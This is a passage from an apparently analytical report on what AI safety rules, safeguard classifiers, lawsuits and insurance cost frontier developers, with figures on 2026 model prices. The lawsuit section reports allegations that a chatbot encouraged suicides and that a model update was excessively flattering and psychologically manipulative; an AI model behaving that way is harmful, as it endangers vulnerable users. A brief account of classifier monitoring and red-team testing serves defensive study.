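A 17 percent overhead would be far more serious than any of these amounts. The figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels research institute CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. CEPS explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the figure applies only to high-risk systems, and only at companies that do not already meet any of the requirements. High-risk is a legal category based on how people use a system. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who is admitted. The study does not estimate the cost of the European duties on general-purpose models, which came later.

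People began quoting the 17% estimate without its conditions almost immediately. In April 2021, the headline of DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* applied it to "total AI investment costs". That July, the Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) treated it as an overhead on all AI spending, according to CEPS. Mueller, who wrote that report, announced the resulting total in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* and added that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the costs were "largely overstated".

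CEPS objected that its study assumed only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. On that assumption, 17 percent of spending on high-risk systems is 1.7 percent of all AI spending, and the €31 billion estimate falls to about €3 billion. The cost would be lower still because most companies already do some of what the law requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended his figure by arguing that the outcome depends on what share of systems regulators will treat as high-risk. CEPS accepts that researchers could dispute its own figure of 10 percent for that share. Mueller also said that he had included the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff had left this out because they believed most AI companies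 already had one, so this part of the dispute is about what companies would have done without the law.

CEPS estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. The Future Society's memo applied the €330,000 figure to every model and left out upkeep. This overstates the cost for a developer that already has such a system and understates it for one that must build and maintain its first.

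Recent publications still cite the number. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) keeps part of the original condition by applying the 17 percent to "affected AI efforts". *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld, 2026) has the same total in its headline as Mueller's five-year-old report. Fortune's 17 percent probably comes from the same study. If so, critics of American frontier laws are quoting the worst case for a European company with no compliance procedures and a product such as exam-grading software.

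### Losses that compliance bills leave out

A company's compliance costs may be quite different from what its customers lose. The annexes to Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticize the Commission's study on this point because it only added up compliance costs.

The consultancy's own model for the UK government compared each of two options, a central AI regulator and a set of changes to existing sector rules, with a baseline of no new AI regulation. In the model, each option could affect the market by banning products, raising costs, changing customers' trust or making investors less certain. The assumptions about pass-through, closures and trust described earlier determined the results.

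Bans reduced the value of the AI market much more than any other measure in the model. This makes sense because customers can still buy a product if its price rises slightly, while a ban takes away everything it was worth to them. Regulation can also remove products without explicitly banning them. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that Europe's 2018 privacy regulation led about a third of the apps on Google's store to exit, and that this cut consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third. For frontier AI, the comparable loss would come from a developer withholding a model, and counting compliance hours would not measure it.

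Frontier Economics found that greater trust could offset a significant part of the costs, though the evidence for this, described earlier, is thin. It put no value on the harm that regulation prevents. It also left out lost research and the productivity of businesses that use AI, so its totals cover the market for AI products, not national welfare. It did count costs to the many ordinary firms that build AI tools for their own use, and suggested that broad rules could cost them a substantial amount. Nearly all of these firms would fall outside the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

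### The running cost of classifiers

The estimates so far are mainly of fixed costs, but safeguard classifiers add to marginal cost because they require more computing. In early 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* described classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called their cost "moderate". Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later put that cost at 23.7 percent more computing, along with a small rise in refusals of harmless questions.

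In the three-firm market, serving a million tokens cost $4. If that cost were all computing, the first classifiers would add 95 cents to it, close to the $1 increase assumed for that market, and the price would rise by about 71 cents.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. It resisted attacks better than the earlier pair of classifiers but used 50 percent more computing. They then reduced computing to far below the earlier pair's level by splitting the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computing checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more.

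The largest saving came from replacing the first stage with a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes internal numbers called activations at every step, and the probe uses a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

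Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, without letting it block anyone. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. They report a computing overhead of 3.5 percent of what the previous classifiers used, not of what the model itself uses. If the previous classifiers added 23.7 percent to the model's computing, the new ones add about 0.8 percent, which agrees with Anthropic's own figure of about 1 percent. The widely advertised fortyfold saving is relative to the compute-intensive single classifier; relative to the previous classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold.

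If the classifiers increased the $4 marginal cost by 1 percent, they would add 4 cents to it and raise the price by 3 cents. That increase would be too small to distinguish from the effects of other factors on the price.

However, the figure covers only one group of dangers, and nearly all of the remaining overhead comes from the second stage. A filter for cyberattacks might escalate many more exchanges to that stage, because legitimate security work looks a lot like hacking. If it escalated 22 percent of exchanges instead of 5.5 percent, the overhead would be roughly 3 percent, still far below the 2025 figure.

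Making the system cheaper to run also required expensive development. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final version and found one serious weakness. At the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for outside experts, their time would cost about $650,000, more than The Future Society's entire allowance for outside evaluation of a 10^26 model. Anthropic recruited the testers through a bounty programme and may have paid less. Either way, it has replaced a marginal cost with a fixed one, which in theory should reduce the effect on prices.

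### Spending that Anthropic has disclosed

Accounts of actual spending would be more useful than these estimates. Anthropic became a possible source when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. The cover describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a purpose that includes the responsible development of AI. Such a company would presumably pay for some safety work even if no law required it, but the duty does not specify an amount.

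*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing. They include $141 billion raised, $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, but no figure for safety or compliance. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reported that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would pace its development only together with the rest of the industry, which is what one would expect from the three-firm example.

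Developers would find it hard to report safety spending as a single figure, because American companies normally report expenses by function. Spending on researchers who design a safety classifier would fall under research and development, on the computing that runs it under the cost of serving customers, and on lawyers who file reports under administration. Much of the research would also serve a commercial purpose, because customers want a model that follows instructions and resists manipulation.

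### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

Estimates based on salaries may soon be out of date if AI systems can do the work. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, argue that this will happen because most duties in proposed AI rules involve tasks done on a computer, and developers are building agents to do such tasks in general. An agent could run safety tests, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law, draft the required reports and answer a regulator's questions. If the rules stay the same, the cost of meeting them should fall.

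Lower costs would help small developers most, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of their budgets. But a rule might take effect before the tools that would lower costs exist. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest that some laws should start only when compliance is cheap. In their example, a ban on exporting certain dangerous models would take effect one month after the government finds an automated test that identifies those models with error rates of no more than 1 percent and costs no more than $10,000 per model.

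They acknowledge the main objection, that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools and leave the public without the rule when it is needed. Officials would also have trouble measuring how much money a tool saves. And someone trying to build a model that can design pathogens could use the automated test to check their progress.

Anthropic's classifiers already show part of this shift. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on AI-generated text and used language models to grade the answers that attackers obtained, but still relied on people to invent the attacks. O'Keefe and Frazier likewise expect some work to require human judgment, and note that software agents cannot guard a data centre. Automated tests also use computing, and its cost, which the 2023 memo left out, would offset part of the saving in salaries.

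Compliance costs would be hardest to reduce for a law that sets a fixed waiting period. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that makes developers wait six months before distributing the weights of their most advanced models. Even if better AI could do all the paperwork in an afternoon, the developer would still have to wait six months. The wait might even cost more, because faster progress would make rivals more likely to release something better during it.

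## Lawsuits, insurance and the price of legal risk

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate websites, with the money going to their authors and publishers. That is roughly a thousand times what The Future Society expected a developer to spend on European compliance for a very large model. OpenAI faces dozens of suits over deaths and other harm that plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. Court records document this legal exposure well, but hardly anyone has measured its effect on prices. The best guide to that effect is whether a legal cost grows as customers use a model more.

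### The authors' settlement

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, which copyright law permits without payment. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", as Claims Journal recounts in *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). A trial scheduled for December 2025 would have decided how much Anthropic owed.

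Anthropic had won the argument about training but still settled because of the possible damages. American law allows $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* multiplies those amounts by the 482,460 books in the case, for a range of $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book, which is four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum.

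Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Authors and publishers had claimed payment for 440,490 of the books, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Each claimed book receives an equal share of the money left after costs. The judge awarded the claimants' lawyers about $101 million, so each share should be a little under $3,200 before interest and administrative expenses.

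The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) splits the money into four payments. The last two, of $450 million each, were due one and two years after preliminary approval in September 2025. They would fall due sooner if Anthropic raised at least $5 billion from private investors or $10 billion in a public offering. Its public offering in November 2026 was far larger than that, so the final payment should fall due by late December 2026 instead of September 2027. The terms suggest that both sides expected the money to come more from investors than from customers.

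Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was a heavy burden when the company signed it, but revenue growth soon lightened it. The investment firm InterCapital, in *Meet the Father of Claude*, puts the company's annualised revenue at $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. The settlement equals eighteen months of revenue at the 2024 rate, two months at the end-of-2025 rate and twelve days at the May 2026 rate.

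A start-up that had downloaded the same books could have owed just as much and might not have survived, because copyright damages depend on how many works a company copied rather than how much it earns. Dozens of similar cases are pending against technology companies, and one of them could push a financially weak developer out of the market.

### Past damages and future licences

Anthropic owes the $1.5 billion however much it sells, so, like any fixed cost, it should not change what Anthropic charges for Claude. The payment settles claims over what Anthropic did with the listed books up to 25 August 2025. It buys no future rights, and the authors' lawyers stress in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that it gives no permission for later training.

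Claude's list prices fit this prediction. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about three weeks after signing the $1.5 billion settlement and charged the same as for Sonnet 4, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. In November 2025 it cut the price of its larger Opus model by two thirds, from $15 and $75 to $5 and $25. This is weak evidence, because cheaper computing or stronger competition could have offset a small increase due to the settlement, but a company trying to recover that money from its customers would be unlikely to start with such a large price cut.

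A licence fee can raise prices if it depends on future use. If publishers charged each of the three firms 10 cents per million tokens sold, the $7 price would rise by 7.5 cents. A royalty of 3 percent of revenue would raise it by about 9 cents. A flat fee of $1 million a year for the same books would leave the price unchanged if every firm stayed in the market.

The settlement did not create a licence. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*, it leaves Anthropic free to train on books it acquires legally. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a copy of a book and train on it without paying the author anything more. At $20 a copy, all 482,460 books would cost less than $10 million, a one-time cost. But other courts may disagree, and a ruling that training requires a licence would make usage-based fees much more likely.

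Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) points out that claims over what Claude writes are also still open. As use grows, so does the number of answers that might reproduce a protected passage, so this risk adds to marginal cost.

### Suits over harm to users

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Two legal groups filed seven more suits that November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had killed themselves, according to Remember Who Did What (誰が何をしたか覚えていよう), a Japanese tracker of AI incidents. By December 2026 the total had reached 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

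On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states also filed separate suits, with large identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of the accusations resemble ones that Meta had settled in August. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Some plaintiffs never used the product they are suing over. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) describes a suit by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Such a plaintiff may not have accepted OpenAI's terms of use, so the company cannot count on those terms to limit its liability.

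Courts have yet to settle how far a developer is responsible for such harm. The families in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* are pursuing that question. But even if they win, the cost might be hard to see in prices. If the 33 suits cost OpenAI $10 million each, the $330 million total would come to 66 cents per person across 500 million users. Many people use ChatGPT for free, so OpenAI could not recover their share through a higher subscription price.

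The risk is also concentrated among children and people in crisis, and developers tend to restrict access when risk is concentrated. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents' suit. That month it also announced a system to estimate users' ages. If the system is unsure, it gives the user the version meant for teenagers. An adult whom it misjudges gets a worse product at the same price until they prove their age.

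The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the suit sped up the parental controls. The bad publicity around the boy's death could have had the same effect without a lawsuit. OpenAI had also changed ChatGPT's behaviour before any of these families sued. In April 2025 it released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days.

A court order or settlement that required a particular change would be much better evidence. Anthropic's settlement with the authors includes one such requirement, that it destroy the pirated files, but people using Claude wouldn't notice that change. The eight state suits might lead to more visible changes, since attorneys general can ask a court to order a company to alter its product. Suits over a product's design might too, such as the one in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, in which a mother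 alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

Lawsuits could also delay releases. The plaintiffs in the seven November suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative. If courts accept that argument, a short testing period will become a legal risk, and developers will have a reason to test for longer.

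### What insurers will cover

Insurance replaces unpredictable claims with a regular premium, which adds to marginal cost if it rises with sales. Because a premium reflects an outside insurer's estimate of expected claims, premiums for frontier developers would be among the most direct measures of what legal risk costs.

Developers cannot rely on insurance for their largest risks. In the registration statement for its public offering, Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also discloses that insurance did not fully cover its settlement with authors and that insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits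 a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

The warning about a catastrophe deserves less weight than the settlement shortfall, which Anthropic has already had to cover from its own funds. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A Claims Journal headline in July 2026 described growing interest in AI exclusions. A business with such a clause in its policy must buy specialist cover or carry the risk itself. Both options add to the cost of using AI, but the increase does not appear in developers' list prices.

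A developer without enough insurance has to rely on its own money, which again favours the largest firms. Few start-ups could pay for the authors' settlement, but the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's accounts would cover it 87 times.

If a possible disaster is too large to insure or pay for, charging more does little to protect the developer, and withholding the model works better. Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations or monitoring showed a need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. It tied these decisions to safety tests, so the statement does not show that a lack of insurance has held back a model.

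### Who gets an indemnity

Developers also act as a kind of insurer for their own customers. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas, include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. It covers claims that a customer's paid use of Claude, or the resulting output, violates someone's intellectual property. It also covers claims about Anthropic's training data.

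The indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, and only if the customer has followed Anthropic's terms. It would not help a company whose Claude-based chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice.

Consumers, by contrast, must indemnify Anthropic under the Claude.ai terms, according to ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification Obligation*, which lists similar clauses at 84 of 343 platforms. The copyright indemnity that OpenAI announced in November 2023 likewise covered ChatGPT Enterprise and the programming interface, but not consumers on the ordinary $20 subscription.

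Indemnities directly link legal risk to price tiers, since business customers get protection that consumers do not. How much businesses pay for it is unclear, because the indemnity is included in the service and business plans differ from consumer plans in many other ways. InterCapital estimates that about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, so the indemnity probably comes with most of what the company sells.

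In an ordinary year, the indemnity might cost Anthropic very little. If claims came to $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1 percent of its annualised revenue in May 2026, too little to detect in the price. But all customers of a model rely on the same training data, so one adverse ruling about that data could expose thousands of them at once. Sellers reports that some of Anthropic's indemnities have no cap, so after such a ruling the company could owe far more than it had allowed for in its prices.

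## What published prices show

List prices are public, unlike insurance premiums and safety budgets. Comparing two prices isolates a safety or compliance cost only if the products differ in little besides their safeguards or regulation. A few pairs of models released in 2026 come close to meeting that condition.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that send requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted users without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both. Fable and Mythos have stayed equal in price since, at $10 and $50 for the 5.1 versions and $8 and $40 for the 5.2 versions, as Franzen (2026) reports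 in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

If safeguards were expensive to run and Anthropic charged only the people who trigger them, Fable would cost more than Mythos, but the expected gap is small. If Anthropic earns the 73 percent gross margin that Zhang and colleagues found typical, a million output tokens sold for $50 cost it $13.50 to supply. Its classifiers for weapons of mass destruction add about 1 percent to computing, and even three times that would come to about 40 cents. Anthropic sets its main prices in whole dollars, so it might well ignore the difference.

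Anthropic may also prefer to charge one price for one model. In that case both prices include the cost of the safeguards, and comparing them doesn't show how large that cost is. Fable's users would still pay nearly all of it, because Mythos has so few users. Mythos also has its own costs, such as vetting customers, which could cancel out any savings on classifiers. The evidence that safeguards cost little is therefore mainly the computing figures, and the equal prices add little to it.

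The equal prices are better evidence about Anthropic's motives. Unlike the two-version seller in the earlier example, Anthropic does not charge security organisations extra, so it probably did not restrict Fable in order to charge them more.

OpenAI does charge more for its specialised models. Its November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, the life-sciences model GPT-6 Rosalind at $15 and $75, and the security model GPT-6 Cyber at $20 and $100. Specialist buyers may be willing to pay more, or the models may have needed extra training. The higher prices may also reflect speed, since OpenAI also charges $20 and $100 for Astra in Fast mode, and its *Pricing* page lists GPT-5.5 Cyber at the same price as GPT-5.5 in Fast mode. The public does not pay more than specialists for the more restricted product at either company.

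Anthropic's prices up to the June launch fit the theory of fixed costs. In April it gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class. In the month before Fable's release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking. Fable and Mythos 5 still launched at less than half the Preview's price. This shows that a large safety project and a large price cut can go together, but the fall doesn't measure the cost of the safeguards, since scarce computing or a less efficient model may have made the Preview expensive.

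Users can also lose value without paying a higher price. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and Opus 4.8 sells for half as much as Fable 5. If Anthropic billed those sessions at Fable's rate but Opus handled them entirely, the average user would lose less than 2.5 percent of what they paid for. A biologist whose sessions nearly all triggered the safeguards could lose almost half.

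### Prices before and after June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, introduced when the models returned, that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable 5 still cost $10 and $50 after its return.

That is weak evidence, because proprietary models' token prices rarely change. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one such change in prices collected from April 2024 to November 2025. A successor's price is a better test. Fable 5.1 kept the base price in September, but the charge for reusing text the model has already processed fell by 75 percent (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens (Anthropic,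 *Claude Model Pricing*, 2026). Software agents reuse a lot of text, so their bills should have gone down.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides a second test. Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcement of 26 June that it would start with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Sol cost $5 and $30, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI warned in *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* that some requests might take longer while extra safety checks ran, a delay that the price does not reflect. By September OpenAI had cut Sol's price to a promotional $4 and $20, and the price of Luna, the smallest model in the family, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20.

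The larger increase came earlier, when GPT-5.5 doubled the price of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI lists at $2.50 and $15. This happened before the export controls and the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, since the cloud-cost company Finout was already describing Fable 5's input price as twice that of GPT-5.5 on 9 June. Some government testing may have come before the doubling. Anthropic describes nearly two years of voluntary work with officials on testing before release, and OpenAI may have had a similar arrangement. But a test before release is a fixed cost, and doubling the token price would be a strange way to recover it.

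| Model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 | Before the June events |
| GPT-5.5 | By 9 June 2026 | $5 | $30 | Before the June events |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | $10 | $50 | Suspended from 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | $5, later $4 | $30, later $20 | Limited preview at the government's request |
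| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | $10 | $50 | Cheaper reuse of processed text |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | $10 | $50 | New top tier |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | $2 | $10 | Replaced GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | $8 | $40 | Safeguards kept |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | $8 | $40 | Stricter safeguards against hacking |

GPT-6 Astra's price was 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional rate, as CloudZero (2026), another cloud-cost company, calculated. But less than three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of the model it replaced, as Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) notes. Government review cannot easily explain both the large increase and the large cut, even if the events of June had a delayed effect on prices. Astra also launched at exactly the price of Fable 5.1, which had come out two days before, so OpenAI was probably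 matching its competitor's price.

With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the price by 20 percent and tightened the safeguards in the same release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). This is evidence against the view that safeguards raise prices, but it does not prove that the safeguards cost nothing. OpenAI might have cut the price further without them, though the difference would be visible only if that cut had been much larger. The stricter rules may also hamper some people who search for software flaws or test security for a living.

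Prices also provide some evidence about the effect of the state laws. Claude Opus 4.5 came out at $5 and $25 in November 2025, before California's law took effect. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), by the software company eesel, notes that the next four versions, up to Opus 5 in July 2026, cost the same. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's prices rose from $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2 to $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Both companies had to obey the same law, so it is unlikely to be the reason for OpenAI's increases. The law could still have stopped Anthropic from cutting the price of Opus, but that seems very unlikely because the required paperwork costs little.

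### The charge for keeping data in one country

Some customers have to keep their data in a particular country because of a law, a contract or company policy, and developers openly charge them for it. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists US-only processing at 1.1 times the standard rate for Claude 4.6 and later models. For Fable 5.2, this means $8.80 and $44 instead of $8 and $40. Companies on usage-based Enterprise plans also pay 1.1 times the rate for their usage, but the same fee per employee, according to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*.

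OpenAI also charges 10 percent more for regional processing on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. It adds 10 percent for servers that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Cloud companies that resell the models add the same 10 percent. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists long prompts at $22 per million input tokens for regional processing and $20 for global. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows Amazon and Microsoft both charging $8.80 per million input tokens and $44 per million output tokens for American processing of the newest Astra. In its separate cloud for US government work, Amazon charges $6 and $30 for Opus 5, 20 percent above the global price.

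This is the clearest surcharge for a compliance need in the developers' price lists. It is visible because only some customers want the service and the seller can bill them separately. The lists show no separate charge for safeguards that run on everyone's requests.

But the 10 percent charge probably doesn't measure compliance costs. Anthropic normally sends requests to any available server in the world to improve performance and availability. A customer who insists on American servers cannot use idle ones elsewhere, so Anthropic needs more American capacity at busy times. The charge adds $4 per million output tokens to Fable 5.2 but only $1 to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, roughly as one would expect if computing were the main cost. Legal paperwork should cost about the same for either model. Several sellers with different data centres also charge exactly 10 percent, so the figure looks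 more like an industry convention than a calculation of each seller's costs.

The charge is also unrelated to testing models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI introduced it three months before the events of June. ChatGPT's Enterprise and Education plans include data residency at no extra charge, although the subscription price may already cover its cost.

The surcharge for regional processing can distort other price comparisons. On Amazon's service, Mythos 5 was available only with regional processing, at $11 and $55, while Fable 5 was also available with global processing, at $10 and $50. The lowest price for Mythos 5, the less restricted model, was therefore 10 percent higher, entirely because of the surcharge.

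### Old abilities get cheaper and new ones cost more

All these comparisons come from a market where prices change very fast. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running AI models on science, mathematics and programming tests by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better methods and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

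Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models were larger and wrote out much longer reasoning before they answered. This cost can rise even while computing gets cheaper. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much of it, the highest-scoring model costs ten times more to run.

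A modest safety cost would almost certainly be invisible against these trends. When the price of a given ability falls fivefold in a year, a 1 percent increase is offset in a little over two days and a 10 percent increase in about three weeks. The trend is also uncertain. For the science test, the 90 percent confidence interval for the yearly fall runs from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 11.5. The programming data are so sparse that they are compatible with no fall at all.

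The study is more useful as a baseline. Its data end in November 2025, before the first of the American state laws took effect, and running the best models was already becoming much more expensive. Anyone who blames the 2026 rules for the price of a new flagship model would have to show that costs rose faster than they had been rising before.

Token prices are also an imperfect guide to what customers pay. Two models with the same rates can produce very different bills if one writes more, and eesel found that the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, affects the bill more than the choice of model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would lower the cost of a task by more than the 20 percent price cut. Safeguards can raise the cost of a task without changing list prices, since a programmer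 who has to rephrase and resend a blocked request may pay for some of the same text twice.

### What $20 a month buys

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in February 2023 and still charges $20 in December 2026. Over the same period, the prices of its main models per million input and output tokens fell from $30 and $60 for GPT-4 to $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, then rose to $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusts what subscribers get instead of changing the fee.

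According to Yotta Labs, individuals can use GPT-6 Astra in ordinary ChatGPT only on the $100 and $200 Pro plans, with a cap on messages. Plus subscribers can use it in OpenAI's work and coding tools. The investment platform INDmoney reports an estimated allowance of 5 to 45 Astra messages every five hours, about half as many as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra uses 2.5 times as many credits per token as Sol, matching the ratio of their dollar prices. OpenAI seems to be rationing Astra by what it costs to run rather than by how dangerous it is.

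At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans until 22 June. After that, subscribers would need to buy usage credits in advance and spend them according to how much they used the model. Anthropic cited limited capacity and unpredictable demand, and said it hoped to restore normal access once it had enough computing capacity. It announced this three days before the export controls, so the controls cannot have caused the move to credits.

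Government action shortened the period in which subscribers had Fable at no extra charge, though it didn't change any prices. Anthropic had promised two weeks. Subscribers got about three days in June and another week in July, when they could use no more than half of their weekly usage limit on the model.

According to Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), Anthropic has included Fable 5 in Max plans and premium business seats since 20 July, for up to half of the weekly limit, while Pro subscribers and users with standard seats pay for credits at the same rates as software developers. At those rates, an afternoon of coding that used a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost a Pro subscriber $20 on top of the monthly fee.

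For that subscriber, the strongest model became much more expensive while the plan's advertised price stayed the same. Safeguards probably contributed very little, because a computing overhead of 1 or even 3 percent would not force a company to remove its best model from its main consumer plan.

### How rivals limit prices

Competition seems to explain the list prices of late 2026 better than regulation does. Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November at 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a price war. OpenAI matched the price eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies charge the same $8 and $40, though their costs for computing, safety work and lawyers surely differ.

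Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, also push prices down. Any company with suitable chips can offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models supplied much of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models still had the best scores. Companies that host open-weight models can also do without safeguard classifiers, so a closed developer could probably pass on only a small part of the cost of its classifiers in the price of a mid-range model.

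Developers have more freedom to set prices at the top of the market, where Fable and Astra have few close substitutes and both companies pay for similar safeguards. If safety costs are raising prices anywhere, it is most likely there. But the premium for a top model does not last long. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science test fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range. Anthropic released Opus 5 six weeks after Fable 5 and said it came close to Fable's intelligence at half the price.

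## How long testing and government review have delayed releases

The delay caused by a test or government review is the time between the date a company would have released a model without it and the date the public could actually use the model. Outsiders nearly always know the second date, but usually only the company knows the first. The date training ended is a poor substitute because developers rarely announce it, and they still have to adjust the model, build safeguards and find enough chips to serve it.

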